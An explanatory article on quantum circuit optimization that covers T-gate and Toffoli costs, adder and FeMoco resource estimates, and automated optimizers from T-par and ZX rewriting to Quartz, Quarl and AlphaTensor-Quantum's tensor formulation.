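# Claude's quantum circuit designs compared with AlphaTensor-Quantum and other automated circuit optimizers

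## What makes a quantum circuit expensive

A quantum computer stores information in qubits and changes it with elementary operations called gates. A quantum circuit is a list of gates in the order the machine applies them. Many circuits can carry out the same calculation, but some need far fewer resources than others, and quantum circuit optimization is the search for those circuits. Researchers do much of this by hand, but they also write programs for it. *Quantum Circuit Optimization with AlphaTensor* (Ruiz, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) describes the most prominent of these programs, AlphaTensor-Quantum, which trains a neural network to find circuits with fewer expensive gates. *Discovering state-of-the-art quantum circuits with large language models* (Gu, Kemeny and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits designed by Claude, Anthropic's general language model. On seven of eight tasks,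 Claude's circuits needed fewer expensive gates and fewer qubits than the best published designs.

These savings matter because qubits are scarce. According to Anthropic's *Designing more efficient quantum circuits with Claude* (2026), existing quantum computers have only hundreds to thousands of qubits, too few for many of the algorithms that promise an advantage over ordinary computers.

### Qubits and gates

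An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a superposition, a weighted combination of the two. The weights, called amplitudes, are complex numbers. A register of N qubits has 2^N amplitudes, one for each string of N bits. Measuring the register returns a single string, and the probability of getting a given string is the squared size of its amplitude. Quantum algorithms work by making the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel, so the sign of an amplitude matters as much as its size.

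A few gates are enough to build all the others. The controlled-NOT, or CNOT, flips one qubit if another is 1. The Hadamard gate turns a definite 0 or 1 into an equal superposition of both. The Z, S and T gates leave the bit values unchanged but multiply the amplitude of the 1 part: Z by −1, S by i, and T by e^(iπ/4), an eighth of a full turn. Two T gates in a row therefore make an S, and two S gates make a Z.

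All of these except T are Clifford gates. An ordinary computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of Clifford gates, so such a circuit offers no significant quantum speedup. Adding T makes the set universal, meaning that circuits of Clifford and T gates can approximate any quantum computation to any desired accuracy.

### Why error correction makes T gates costly

Physical qubits make too many errors for long calculations. Quantum error correction encodes one logical qubit in many physical ones, so that the machine can detect and correct errors as it runs. The leading scheme, the surface code, needs only a flat grid of qubits that interact with their neighbours, and it works if the physical error rate is below roughly 1%. From here on, qubit counts refer to logical qubits unless the text says otherwise.

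The surface code can perform Clifford gates with little overhead, but not T gates. *Halving the cost of quantum addition* (Gidney, 2017) describes a workaround. The machine prepares a spare qubit in a particular superposition, called a "magic state". It then applies a CNOT from the data qubit to the spare, measures the spare and, depending on the result, applies an S gate to the data qubit. Once the magic state is prepared, these steps apply a T gate to the data qubit using only Clifford gates and a measurement.

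The remaining difficulty is making the magic state, which has to be almost free of error. This takes distillation, which uses up many noisy copies to produce a single accurate one. Ruiz and colleagues estimate that a T gate takes about a hundred times the resources of a CNOT between adjacent qubits, measured in qubits multiplied by time. Gidney expects error-corrected machines to spend most of their running time waiting for magic states. This is the argument for judging a circuit only by its T-count, the number of T gates in it.

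The ratio isn't fixed, though. *NVIDIA Simulates 104-Qubit Fault-Tolerant Quantum Processor on JUPITER Supercomputer* (Rojas, 2026) reports on magic state cultivation, a newer method that NVIDIA says could cut the physical qubits needed for fault-tolerant computing by 90% compared with older approaches. As magic states take fewer resources to produce, the rest of the circuit makes up a larger share of the total.

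### The Toffoli gate and its exchange rate

Arithmetic needs a gate that can compute AND. The Toffoli gate acts on three qubits and flips the third if the first two are both 1, taking (x, y, z) to (x, y, z ⊕ xy), where ⊕ is addition modulo 2. If the third qubit starts at 0, it ends up holding x AND y. AND and NOT are enough to build any classical logic, so people who design quantum arithmetic usually count Toffoli gates rather than T gates.

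A Toffoli gate can count as seven, four or two T gates, depending on how it is implemented. It takes seven when built directly from Clifford and T gates with no extra qubits. A gadget reduces this to four by adding a measurement, a correction that depends on the result, and an ancilla, which is a working qubit that the circuit borrows and later returns to its starting state. Gidney and Fowler's *Efficient magic state factories with a catalyzed |CCZ⟩ to 2|T⟩ transformation* presents a factory that makes a magic state for a whole Toffoli, and shows how to turn one such state into two T states using a further T state as a catalyst. The same output can supply either one Toffoli or two T gates, so a Toffoli counts as two T gates. AlphaTensor-Quantum uses this rate when it scores circuits with gadgets.

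The number of T gates assigned to each Toffoli can decide which circuit ranks as better. Suppose one circuit uses ten Toffolis and another does the same job with 30 separate T gates. The first counts as 70 T gates at seven per Toffoli and 40 at four, so it ranks worse at both rates, but at two per Toffoli it counts as 20 and ranks better. Counting only Toffolis would be misleading here, because the second circuit has none. The hardware can also determine which gate to count. *Performance Analysis of a Repetition Cat Code Architecture* (2023) concerns a type of machine whose available non-Clifford gate is the Toffoli, so its circuits would not be measured in T gates.

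### Why every branch costs gates

Classical programs take two liberties that quantum circuits can't. Gu and colleagues set out both.

A classical program can read a value and run only the branch it needs. A quantum circuit's input may be in a superposition of many values, and measuring it would destroy the superposition. The circuit therefore has to contain the gates for every branch, with a qubit controlling whether each branch takes effect. If a program adds in one case and multiplies in another, its circuit has to run the gates for both every time. Even a single "if" can roughly double the number of T gates. Gidney's best adder for n-bit numbers uses about 4n T gates, and the version that adds only when a control qubit is 1 uses about 8n.

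A quantum circuit also can't freely discard values it no longer needs. Quantum gates are reversible, meaning the input can always be recovered from the output, so the circuit can't overwrite an old value. It can't leave the value in a spare qubit either, because amplitudes that should cancel would then belong to states with different leftover values, and they wouldn't cancel. The circuit must therefore uncompute its temporary values, clearing them reversibly until the spare qubits are back at 0. The obvious method is to run the computing gates backwards once the answer is saved, which roughly doubles the number of gates. The temporary values take up qubits until they are cleared.

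Gu and colleagues note that if an application tolerates a small failure rate, a designer can leave out parts of the circuit that only rare inputs need, and that such circuits are also well suited to checking on random inputs.

### A worked example: the temporary AND

Gidney found a way to make half of this compute-and-uncompute cycle free. Take two qubits x and y in an equal superposition of their four possible values:

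½ ( |00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ + |11⟩ )

The circuit brings in an ancilla and writes x AND y into it, which costs four T gates. The last symbol in each term below is the ancilla:

½ ( |00⟩|0⟩ + |01⟩|0⟩ + |10⟩|0⟩ + |11⟩|1⟩ )

The ancilla can now control other gates. In an adder, for instance, it can pass a carry to the next digit. (The formulas leave out whatever other qubits it acts on.)

Then comes the erasure. The circuit applies a Hadamard gate to the ancilla and measures it. The results 0 and 1 are equally likely whatever x and y are, so the measurement gives nothing away about them and does no damage to their superposition. If the result is 0, x and y are back where they started. If it is 1, one sign has come out wrong:

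½ ( |00⟩ + |01⟩ + |10⟩ − |11⟩ )

The term with the wrong sign is the one in which the AND was 1. A controlled-Z gate corrects it by flipping the sign when both qubits are 1. Controlled-Z is a Clifford gate, so the erasure takes no T gates. Running the computation in reverse would have taken a net two T gates.

Measurement can't help in the same way with computing the AND, so computing it takes four T gates while uncomputing it takes none. The trick can replace a pair of Toffolis only if the second undoes the first and the ancilla's presence doesn't disturb anything in between.

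Addition has many such pairs, since each digit produces a carry that the circuit must later clear. The standard adder, which Cuccaro and colleagues published in 2004, uses about 2n Toffolis for n-bit numbers, and the best known way to build them took about 8n T gates in total. That figure stood for more than a decade until Gidney halved it to 4n. *Measurement-based uncomputation of quantum circuits for modular arithmetic* (2024) counts Toffolis instead of T gates, with each temporary AND as one Toffoli, and gives a total of n for the whole adder.

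The saving applies to any computation built from additions. An earlier estimate for factoring a 2,048-bit number with Shor's algorithm was 2 trillion magic states, at seven per Toffoli gate. Gidney's constructions cut the average to about 2.7 per gate and the total to 800 billion.

### Gates against qubits

Gidney's adder needs more qubits than Cuccaro's because it keeps about n ancillas, one for each carry, instead of a single one. *Shor's algorithm is possible with as few as 10,000 reconfigurable atomic qubits* (2026) gives the total requirements of Gidney's adder as 3n qubits, n Toffolis and n mid-circuit measurements. Adding two 32-bit numbers takes roughly 64 Toffolis on 65 qubits with Cuccaro's design and 32 Toffolis on 96 qubits with Gidney's.

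The same trade occurs when a circuit loads a table of classical data. In *Even more efficient quantum computations of chemistry through tensor hypercontraction*, Lee, Berry and colleagues (2020) use a method whose gate count grows only with the square root of the amount of data, if the number of ancillas grows at the same rate. *Trading T gates for dirty qubits in state preparation and unitary synthesis* proves that a trade of this kind is close to optimal.

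The Toffoli–qubit product is one measure that combines gates and qubits. It multiplies the Toffoli count by the largest number of qubits in use at any moment. Gu and colleagues score circuits this way. For the two adders alone, the product is 4,160 for Cuccaro's and 3,072 for Gidney's, so Gidney's is still lower, but by a smaller margin than on Toffoli count.

If the addition is part of a larger circuit that uses 10,000 Toffolis elsewhere and never needs more than 65 qubits, Cuccaro's adder brings the total to 10,064 Toffolis on 65 qubits, a product of about 654,000. Gidney's brings it to 10,032 Toffolis on 96 qubits, a product of about 963,000. Gidney's adder gives the lower T-count and Toffoli count, but Cuccaro's gives the lower product, because the 31 extra qubits Gidney's needs for one brief step are multiplied by the Toffoli count of the entire circuit. If the rest of the circuit already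 had 31 idle qubits during that step, Gidney's adder would give the lower product.

Gidney also accounted for the space ancillas take up, which the machine could otherwise use to make magic states. By his figures, holding one ancilla for one measurement step is equivalent to using 1/480 of a T state. His adder then needs the equivalent of 4n + n²/480 T states to add n-bit numbers, against 8n for Cuccaro's, so it needs more than Cuccaro's once the numbers are longer than 1,920 bits. A hybrid of the two should switch over at 960 bits, or at about 5,760 if the machine can store idle qubits more compactly. Gidney warns that these thresholds will change as hardware designs do.

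So no single score is right for every machine. *Leveraging verifiable structure in quantum circuits to find more efficient compilations* (2026), another study of circuit design with AI, uses a score that weights qubits more heavily than Toffolis. A circuit tuned for one score may be mediocre by another.

### What better design has been worth: FeMoco

Chemistry has the longest-running record of reductions in the resources a quantum circuit needs. FeMoco is the cluster of iron, molybdenum, sulphur and carbon at the active site of nitrogenase, the enzyme bacteria use to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia. Industry makes ammonia from nitrogen at high temperature and pressure, and chemists don't know in detail how the enzyme does it without them. The benchmark task is to compute the lowest energy of FeMoco's electrons, in a simplified model with 54 orbitals, accurately enough to be useful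 for chemistry.

*Elucidating Reaction Mechanisms on Quantum Computers* (Reiher, Wiebe and colleagues, 2016) gave the first full estimate of 1.0 × 10^14 T gates on 111 qubits. Later tables date the estimate to 2017, when the paper appeared in a journal, and list it as 50 trillion Toffolis, which is equivalent at two T gates per Toffoli. *Fast quantum simulation of electronic structure by spectrum amplification* (Low, King and colleagues, 2025) lists the estimates that followed. The last column here multiplies that paper's two counts.

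| Year | Main innovation | Qubits | Toffolis | Toffoli–qubit product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | First estimate, simulating time in short steps | 111 | 5.0 × 10^13 | 5.6 × 10^15 |
| 2019 | Qubitization with single factorization | 3,320 | 9.5 × 10^10 | 3.2 × 10^14 |
| 2020 | Double factorization | 3,600 | 2.3 × 10^10 | 8.3 × 10^13 |
| 2020 | Tensor hypercontraction | 2,142 | 5.3 × 10^9 | 1.1 × 10^13 |
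| 2024 | Double factorization using symmetries | 1,994 | 2.6 × 10^9 | 5.2 × 10^12 |
| 2025 | Spectrum amplification | 1,137 | 3.41 × 10^8 | 3.9 × 10^11 |

The Toffoli count fell from 50 trillion to 341 million, a factor of nearly 150,000. (Low and colleagues give the reduction as seven orders of magnitude in their introduction, but the figures in their table support five.) The product of Toffoli count and qubit count fell by a factor of about 14,000, because the later methods use ten times as many qubits as the first. The difference is clearest between 2017 and 2019, when the Toffoli count fell by a factor of more than 500 but the number of qubits rose thirtyfold, so the product fell by a factor of only about 18.

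Running time is separate from all of these measures. Reiher and colleagues estimated it for three versions of their algorithm. The version with the fewest T gates and qubits would take 12 days. Another used 1,982 qubits and 30 times as many T gates, but would take 11 hours because it ran many operations in parallel. Both estimates rely on the generous assumption that a T gate takes 10 nanoseconds. Lee and colleagues later calculated that just distilling the magic states for the original calculation would occupy a million physical qubits for four decades. They estimated that their own 2020 method would take under four days on about four million physical qubits. Low and colleagues estimate that the 2025 method needs 2.7 hours on 3.2 million.

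Most of this progress came from mathematics, and deleting gates from the 2017 circuit would not have led to these newer circuits. The factorizations describe more compactly how the electrons repel one another. Spectrum amplification works with a kind of square root of the energy function. The square root of a small number is much larger than the number, so a coarser measurement, which takes less computation, is enough.

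Small reductions still add up, because the algorithm repeats one basic step a great many times and a Toffoli removed from that step is removed from every repetition. *Exact verification of Givens rotation circuits for efficient quantum phase estimation* (2026) starts from Low and colleagues' circuits and, by simplifying adders and merging rotations, cuts the run time for a larger 76-orbital model of FeMoco from 8.71 to 7.81 hours. Designers can also now choose how to balance qubits against Toffolis. *Quantum Simulation of First-Quantised Chemistry with a Sum-of-Squares Representation* (2026) gives circuits for the 54-orbital task ranging from 167 qubits to more than 1,000, with the Toffoli count falling as the number of qubits increases.

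FeMoco has become a weaker argument for building a quantum computer. *Classical computational simulation of the FeMo-cofactor model to chemical accuracy* (2026) reports that ordinary computers have simulated the 76-orbital model of the cluster's resting state, the one used in most of the quantum estimates, to the accuracy chemists want. The history of those estimates is still a fair record of progress in circuit design.

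## Compilers that rewrite circuits by rule and by search

The better FeMoco circuits came mostly from changing the algorithm. Specialized optimizers instead take a finished circuit, with no information about what it is for, and look for one that computes exactly the same thing but uses fewer resources.

The basic tool of these compilers is the rewrite rule, which replaces one fragment of a circuit with another that has the same effect. Two identical CNOTs in a row undo each other, so an optimizer can delete both. A replacement is safe wherever the fragment occurs, because the circuit's matrix is the product of its fragments' matrices, and swapping one factor for an equal one doesn't change the product. An optimizer therefore has to check only the small fragment, not the whole circuit, whose matrix has 2^n rows for n qubits. The two fragments may still differ by a factor common to every amplitude,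 since no measurement can detect it.

### Merging T gates on the same parity

Some of the most useful rewrites involve T gates that are far apart. Take two qubits holding x and y, and this circuit:

1. A CNOT from the first qubit to the second, which then holds x ⊕ y.
2. A T gate on the second qubit.
3. The same CNOT again, which returns the second qubit to y.
4. A CNOT from the second qubit to the first, which then holds x ⊕ y.
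5. A T gate on the first qubit.
6. The CNOT from step 4 again, which returns the first qubit to x.

Write ω for e^(iπ/4), the factor a T gate applies when its qubit holds 1. The two T gates here sit on different qubits, but both act on the value x ⊕ y. Together they contribute

ω^(x⊕y) · ω^(x⊕y) = ω^(2(x⊕y)) = i^(x⊕y)

which is what one S gate does to a qubit holding x ⊕ y. The six gates can therefore shrink to three: CNOT, S, CNOT. Both versions leave the inputs 00 and 11 alone and multiply 01 and 10 by i. The T-count drops from two to zero.

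Amy, Maslov and Mosca built an optimizer called T-par around this idea (*Polynomial-time T-depth Optimization of Clifford+T circuits via Matroid Partitioning*, 2013). It goes through the circuit and records the parity each T gate acts on, meaning the XOR of some subset of the input bits. For each parity it adds up the powers of ω, modulo 8 because ω^8 = 1. An even total needs only Clifford gates, and an odd total needs one T gate. T-par then uses the parities and their totals to build a new circuit that runs as many T gates as possible in parallel.

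The same bookkeeping explains why a Toffoli built directly from Clifford and T gates takes seven T gates. Apart from two Hadamards, a Toffoli multiplies the amplitude by −1, or ω^4, when all three bits are 1. Written in parities, the exponent is

4xyz = x + y + z − (x⊕y) − (x⊕z) − (y⊕z) + (x⊕y⊕z)

A Toffoli has seven parities, each with an odd coefficient, and neighbouring Toffolis often share some of them. In one example from Amy and colleagues, two Toffolis share a control qubit, so two T gates on that qubit merge and the T count falls from 14 to 12.

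A Hadamard gate replaces the value on its qubit with a new one, so T gates before and after it usually act on different parities and can't be merged. T-par leaves the Hadamards in place and moves a T gate past one only if the T gate's parity is still available on the other side.

On 29 circuits, mostly for arithmetic, T-par cut the T-count by 39.9% on average without using ancillas. One of them, a 24-qubit circuit that adds 8-bit numbers, has also been a benchmark for later optimizers. T-par reduced its T-count from 399 to 215 in a few milliseconds. The largest circuit had 192 qubits and 28,672 T gates, and T-par removed 43% of the T gates in about 26 hours.

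### TODD: cancelling T gates in larger groups

Merging T gates in pairs doesn't always give the lowest count. Four input bits have 15 different parities, and for any input, either none or exactly eight of them equal 1. If a circuit applies a T gate to each parity, the amplitude is multiplied by ω^0 or ω^8, which both equal 1. The 15 T gates therefore have no effect, but T-par would keep them because no two act on the same parity.

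*An Efficient Quantum Compiler that Reduces T Count* (Heyfron and Campbell, 2017) introduced TODD (Third Order Duplicate and Destroy), an optimizer that can remove T gates. TODD picks two of the circuit's parities and computes their XOR, z. It then looks for a group of parities that includes one of the pair but not the other, and XORs z into every member of the group. This makes the two parities equal, so their T gates merge. The change must preserve the circuit's function up to Clifford gates, which the program can put back afterwards. TODD finds suitable groups by solving linear equations in 0s and 1s.

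In the example with 15 parities, if the pair is x₁⊕x₂ and x₂, then z is x₁. The group is the eight parities that include x₁, and XORing x₁ into each of them removes it. Seven become copies of the seven parities without x₁, and the eighth, x₁ alone, becomes empty. Each copy cancels with its original, so no T gates remain.

Finding the shortest possible list is a tensor decomposition problem, which is the form in which AlphaTensor-Quantum takes it on.

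TODD replaces each Hadamard inside the circuit with a gadget that uses one ancilla, which leaves a single stretch of CNOT and T gates to optimize. Heyfron and Campbell ran it successfully on 32 circuits of up to 36 qubits, and it beat the best earlier T-count on all but one, by 20% on average.

The gadgets require many extra qubits, however. TODD reduced the 8-bit adder to 129 T gates, compared with an earlier best of 213, but it needed 71 ancillas in addition to the original 24 qubits and took more than 11 hours to run. Multiplying T gates by qubits gives about 5,100 for the earlier circuit and 12,300 for TODD's, so TODD's adder is worse by that measure. Users can cap the number of ancillas. The adder needed 212 T gates with a cap of 13, one fewer than the earlier best, and 283 with no gadgets.

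Running time is still a problem for this family. *A Lazy Resynthesis Approach for Simultaneous T Gate and Two-Qubit Gate Optimization* (2025) treats FastTODD, a faster successor to TODD presented in *Lower T-count with faster algorithms*, as the state of the art for reducing T-count. In the *Lazy Resynthesis* experiments, FastTODD failed to finish two of the standard benchmark circuits within 24 hours.

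### Simplifying a circuit as a graph

There is also a way past Hadamards that needs no ancillas. Kissinger and van de Wetering (2019), in *Reducing T-count with the ZX-calculus*, first turn the circuit into a ZX-diagram, a graph whose nodes carry angles. A T gate becomes a node with the angle π/4. Only the connections between nodes matter, so the diagram isn't bound to the order of the gates, and it allows simplifications that have no counterpart in circuits. The method repeats a few kinds of step:

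- It fuses connected nodes of the same type and adds their angles.
- It deletes interior nodes whose angle is a multiple of π/2 (the Clifford ones) and rewires their neighbours to compensate. When it deletes a node with angle π/2, for example, it connects every pair of neighbours that had no edge between them and disconnects every pair that had one.
- Where a T angle blocks a deletion, it moves the angle onto a small side branch. (The technical name is "phase gadget", but this has nothing to do with gadgets made of ancillas and measurements.)
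- It merges side branches that connect to exactly the same nodes. Two angles of π/4 add up to π/2, which is Clifford, so the result can be deleted in turn.

In a circuit without Hadamards, the side branches are T-par's parities, and merging two of them is the rewrite worked out above. The graph version extends that rewrite to circuits with Hadamards.

The simplified diagram no longer looks like a circuit, and converting it back can produce more gates than there were at the start. Kissinger and van de Wetering avoid the conversion with a method they call phase teleportation. They label each T gate's angle and track which labels merge during the simplification. When two merge, they return to the original circuit, add the second gate's angle to the first's, and set the second's to zero. The CNOTs and Hadamards stay where they were.

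On 36 benchmark circuits, the method beat the best earlier ancilla-free T-count on six and matched it on 20, usually within seconds on a laptop. It reduced the 8-bit adder to 173 T gates on its original 24 qubits, and to 167 when TODD processed the result without gadgets. The earlier records came from quite different methods, and Kissinger and van de Wetering read the 20 ties as a sign that those T-counts are some kind of local optimum. Different methods can still agree on a T-count that isn't minimal, as on one five-qubit circuit where T-par and TODD both stop at 16 T gates and the ZX method reaches eight.

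Optimization time grows faster than circuit size. *Numerical Evaluation of ZX Calculus Optimization for Solovay Kitaev Quantum Circuit Synthesis* (2026) timed ZX rewriting at four settings, each producing a circuit about five times longer than the last. The time rose from 3 milliseconds to 4.2 seconds, a factor of about 1,270.

ZX-diagrams can also check an optimizer's work. The checker joins the original circuit to the new one run backwards and simplifies the combination. If only bare wires remain, the simplification steps prove that the circuits are equal; otherwise, the check is inconclusive. All of Kissinger and van de Wetering's results passed. They also checked the published output of an earlier rule-based optimizer, and the check was inconclusive for one 26-qubit circuit. A separate verification tool then showed that this circuit was wrong, so an optimizer can have bugs even if its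 rewrite rules are exact.

### Letting a program find the rules

People wrote the rules for all of these optimizers. Quartz, from Xu, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Quartz*, generates its own for whatever gates a machine offers:

1. It lists small circuits up to a set size, such as six gates on three qubits, and skips those that it can already derive from others.
2. It computes a fingerprint of each one from the same randomly chosen input. Circuits with different fingerprints can't be equivalent.
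3. Where fingerprints match, it asks a theorem prover to show that the circuits agree on every input and for every rotation angle.
4. Each proven pair becomes a rule that works in both directions.

Quartz uses random inputs to find candidate rules, then keeps only those it can prove correct. With the limits in step 1 and a gate set common in research, it produced 56,152 rules in 23 minutes.

To optimize a circuit, Quartz keeps a queue of versions. It takes the one with the fewest gates, applies every rule wherever it fits, and puts the results in the queue. It throws away versions with more gates than the best so far but keeps those with the same number, because a rewrite that doesn't reduce the gate count can make a later one possible. In a multiplier circuit, for example, Quartz reduced the gate count by four with a sequence of five rewrites, the first three of which left it unchanged.

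Given up to 24 hours per circuit, Quartz removed an average of 28.7% of all gates from 26 benchmark circuits, compared with 27.3% for the best hand-tuned optimizer. The lead was bigger on an IBM gate set (30% to 23%) and on one from Rigetti, another hardware maker (49% to 39%). Part of the reduction comes from two handwritten passes that Quartz runs before its search, which removed 18.6% of gates on the first gate set. One of them merges rotations on the same parity, much as T-par does. Xu and colleagues kept it because it can merge gates any distance apart, which a rule covering six gates can't do.

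Two later programs address this weakness in different ways. *Optimizing Quantum Circuits, Fast and Slow*, by Amanda Xu, Molavi and colleagues (2025), presents GUOQ, which mixes quick rewrites with a slower operation that rebuilds a piece of the circuit from scratch. On a gate set for IBM's Eagle processor, GUOQ removed 28% of two-qubit gates on average, compared with 18% for the best research competitor and 7% for an industrial toolkit. *Synthesis of Compact and Expressive Quantum-Circuit Optimizations*, by Qiang and Gu (2026), presents QSYMB, which generates rules containing a placeholder for a subcircuit of any length. One such rule cancels two identical CNOTs separated by other gates, provided that moving a CNOT past those gates doesn't change what the circuit does. QSYMB removed more two-qubit gates than GUOQ on 67% of the benchmark circuits for the Eagle gate set, and more than Quartz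 on 82%.

### Learning which rewrite comes next

With thousands of rules and hundreds of gates, the hard part is choosing which rewrite to apply next. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Quarl*, measured how little the gate count helps with this choice. They took a 58-gate circuit of three Toffolis and found about 162 million circuits within seven rewrites of it. For more than half of the 200 they picked at random, the shortest route to a circuit with fewer gates took over four rewrites. Sometimes the gate count has to go up before it can go down. The best version they found had 36 gates when they allowed rewrites that add gates, and 46 when they didn't.

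Their optimizer, Quarl, uses reinforcement learning, in which a neural network improves by trial and error. At each step, the network chooses a gate and then a rule to apply there, and its reward is the drop in gate count. It bases these choices mainly on each gate's surroundings, so what it learns on small circuits carries over to larger ones. Li and colleagues trained it on six small circuits for eight hours, then spent six hours on further training and search for each circuit they wanted to optimize.

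Quarl removed 35.8% of the gates on average, compared with 28.3% for the best existing optimizer. On certain circuits, it also learned to do something like parity merging. Because the network can only choose among proven rules, a bad choice wastes time but can't change what the circuit computes. *Reinforcement Learning Based Quantum Circuit Optimization via ZX-Calculus* (2025) applies the same approach to ZX-diagrams.

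| Optimizer | What it reduces | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-par (2013) | T gates | 29 circuits, 5–192 qubits | 39.9% fewer than the original |
| TODD (2017) | T gates | 32 circuits, 5–36 qubits before ancillas | 20% fewer than the earlier record |
| ZX method (2019) | T gates | 36 circuits, 5–191 qubits | Beat the earlier record on 6, matched it on 20 |
| Quartz (2022) | All gates | 26 circuits, 45–1,347 gates | 28.7% fewer than the original |
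| Quarl (2023) | All gates | 26 circuits, 45–900 gates | 35.8% fewer than the original |
| GUOQ (2025) | Two-qubit gates | IBM Eagle gate set | 28% fewer than the original |
| QSYMB (2026) | Two-qubit gates | IBM Eagle gate set | 27.4% fewer than the original |

The percentages can't be used to rank the optimizers, because they count different gates and start from different baselines. The last four were built for today's machines, which have no error correction and make most of their errors on two-qubit gates. On an error-corrected machine, a circuit with 30% fewer gates may need almost as many resources to run if it keeps all its T gates.

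### Networks that write the circuit themselves

A network can also write out a new circuit directly, without following rules, but then nothing guarantees that the output is correct. AMD's *When “Close Enough” Isn’t Enough* (2026) describes a test of this approach with a transformer, the type of network behind language models. The company's researchers trained a small transformer, with 44.8 million parameters, on 200,000 pairs of circuits with up to six qubits. Each pair consisted of a random Clifford+T circuit padded with redundant gates and a version simplified by PyZX, Kissinger and van de Wetering's software.

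Only 7% of the outputs computed the same thing as the input, although all were valid circuits and their average T-count of 2.89 was close to PyZX's 2.83. The rate was 62.5% for targets of up to nine gates, 8% for 10 to 14 gates, and zero for anything longer. The number of qubits affected the rate much less than circuit length did.

AMD calls this problem autoregressive drift. The network writes one gate at a time based on the gates it has already written, so an early mistake disrupts all the later ones. Its first gate matched PyZX's only 56% of the time, though that figure somewhat overstates the problem because a correct circuit can begin with a different gate. Tripling the network's size raised the success rate only to 9.5%.

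Drawing many candidates and discarding the wrong ones helped more. With 200 candidates per input, 22.5% of inputs got at least one correct circuit, and each input took 45 seconds. PyZX was correct every time and took 0.006 seconds. Increasing the training data from 200,000 to 500,000 pairs helped most. It raised the success rate with 100 candidates from 21% to 39.5%, although the rate for circuits of 26 gates or more stayed near zero.

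The same kind of network did far better on circuits with continuously adjustable angles. It got the arrangement of gates right, and a numerical optimizer then tuned the angles. On six qubits, 95% of the results scored within 1% of perfect for closeness to the target operation. Clifford+T circuits have no angles to tune, so one wrong gate usually ruins the result.

Diffusion models start from random noise and refine the whole output over many steps, rather than writing it from left to right. University of Innsbruck's *Designing better quantum circuits with AI* reports on a diffusion model, developed with NVIDIA, that chooses gates and their angles together. It rediscovered the textbook circuit for the quantum Fourier transform, a component of many quantum algorithms, and the university describes its circuits as significantly shorter than those from competing methods. A program from Berkeley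 Lab gives every candidate gate an adjustable value between "absent" and "present" and tunes all the values at once by gradient descent. It also recovered a Fourier transform circuit, on four qubits, from a template that included gates the circuit didn't need.

### How far exact rewriting can go

Barring bugs, a rewriting optimizer preserves what a circuit computes, but its output usually stays close to the original design. Kissinger and van de Wetering's benchmarks include two 8-bit adders with different designs. Their method reduces one from 399 T gates to 173 and the other from 266 to 56. The adders may differ in details such as the final carry, but hardly by enough to explain the threefold gap between the optimized counts. Gidney's design uses about four T gates per bit, so it would need around 32.

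A complete set of rules can turn any circuit into any other that computes the same function, but the chain of rewrites may be very long and may pass through much larger circuits. *Local Optimization of Quantum Circuits* aims to guarantee local quality rather than find the best circuit overall. Many of the global problems are in QMA, the quantum counterpart of NP, so an efficient method that always finds the optimum may not exist.

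Other savings are impossible for an exact optimizer because they slightly change what the circuit computes. These include leaving out gates that only rare inputs need and changing how a molecule's energy is approximated, as the FeMoco factorizations did.

Building a circuit directly from its matrix would avoid the dependence on a starting design, but the matrix for n qubits has 4^n entries. That is 4,096 for six qubits, the most AMD tried, and about 280 trillion for the 24-qubit adder. Search time grows even faster. Heyfron and Campbell wrote a brute-force program that finds the fewest T gates for a circuit of CNOT and T gates. It took about ten minutes on six qubits, and they estimated that seven would take more than 91 years, even if the computer could check a candidate every clock cycle.

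## How AlphaTensor-Quantum turns gate reduction into a game

AlphaTensor-Quantum works with the same lists of parities as TODD but uses a trained neural network to look for shorter ones. Researchers at Google DeepMind, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and the University of Amsterdam developed it from AlphaTensor, a DeepMind program that finds faster ways to multiply matrices. AlphaTensor came from AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. *Discovering novel algorithms with AlphaTensor* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) calls the program the first extension of AlphaZero to mathematics.

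The approach carries over because reducing multiplications and reducing T gates both involve writing a tensor, here a three-dimensional array of numbers, as a sum of as few simple pieces as possible.

### Isolating the T gates

The tensor can describe only CNOT and T gates, so Ruiz and colleagues first separate these from the rest of the circuit:

1. They merge as many T gates as they can with Kissinger and van de Wetering's phase teleportation.
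2. They rewrite the circuit to leave as few internal Hadamards as possible. A Hadamard is internal if there are T gates on both sides that it can't move past. In the sequence H T H T H, only the middle one is internal.
3. They replace each internal Hadamard with an ancilla, some Clifford gates and a measurement, as TODD does. Some measurement results call for a correction, but the corrections are Clifford operations and can wait until the end of the circuit.
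4. They move the remaining Clifford gates to the two ends. This leaves a middle block of CNOT and T gates that changes no bit values and only multiplies amplitudes.

Each internal Hadamard adds a qubit. A five-qubit circuit for the quantum Fourier transform has 38 of them, so it grows to 43 qubits. If a benchmark circuit exceeds 60 qubits after this step, Ruiz and colleagues split it into pieces and optimize each separately, so T gates in different pieces can no longer cancel.

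### From T gates to a tensor

Each T gate in the middle block acts on a parity of the N qubits. The program records the parity as a vector of N bits, with a 1 for each qubit in the parity. On three qubits holding x, y and z, a T gate on x⊕z becomes 101.

Many different lists of vectors describe the same operation, and the signature tensor shows which ones do. To derive it, write the block's effect as multiplying each amplitude by ω^f, where ω is the T gate's factor e^(iπ/4) and f is the sum of all the parities. Ordinary arithmetic turns an XOR into products:

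x ⊕ y = x + y − 2xy

Every further variable brings another factor of 2. A product of four variables therefore has a factor of 8, and it drops out because ω^8 = 1. What remains always has the form

f = Σ aᵢxᵢ + 2 Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ + 4 Σ cᵢⱼₖxᵢxⱼxₖ

The a coefficients count T gates. The b's count controlled-S gates, which multiply the amplitude by i when two qubits are both 1. The c's count controlled-controlled-Z (CCZ) gates, which multiply it by −1 when three qubits are all 1. Two identical gates of any of these types make a Clifford gate or cancel, so it matters only whether each coefficient is odd or even.

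The signature tensor stores this information in an N × N × N cube of bits. The entry (i, i, i) is 1 if aᵢ is odd. Entries that name two different qubits do the same for the b's, and entries that name three do it for the c's. A single T gate with vector u gives a cube that is 1 at (i, j, k) exactly when u has a 1 in positions i, j and k. The notation for this cube is u⊗u⊗u. For a block with R T gates, the tensor is

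𝒯 = u₁⊗u₁⊗u₁ + u₂⊗u₂⊗u₂ + … + u_R⊗u_R⊗u_R (mod 2)

Mathematicians call such a sum a Waring decomposition. Two circuits of CNOT and T gates perform the same operation, up to Clifford gates, if and only if they have the same signature tensor. Any list of vectors that produces the same tensor can therefore replace the original, and a shorter list needs fewer T gates.

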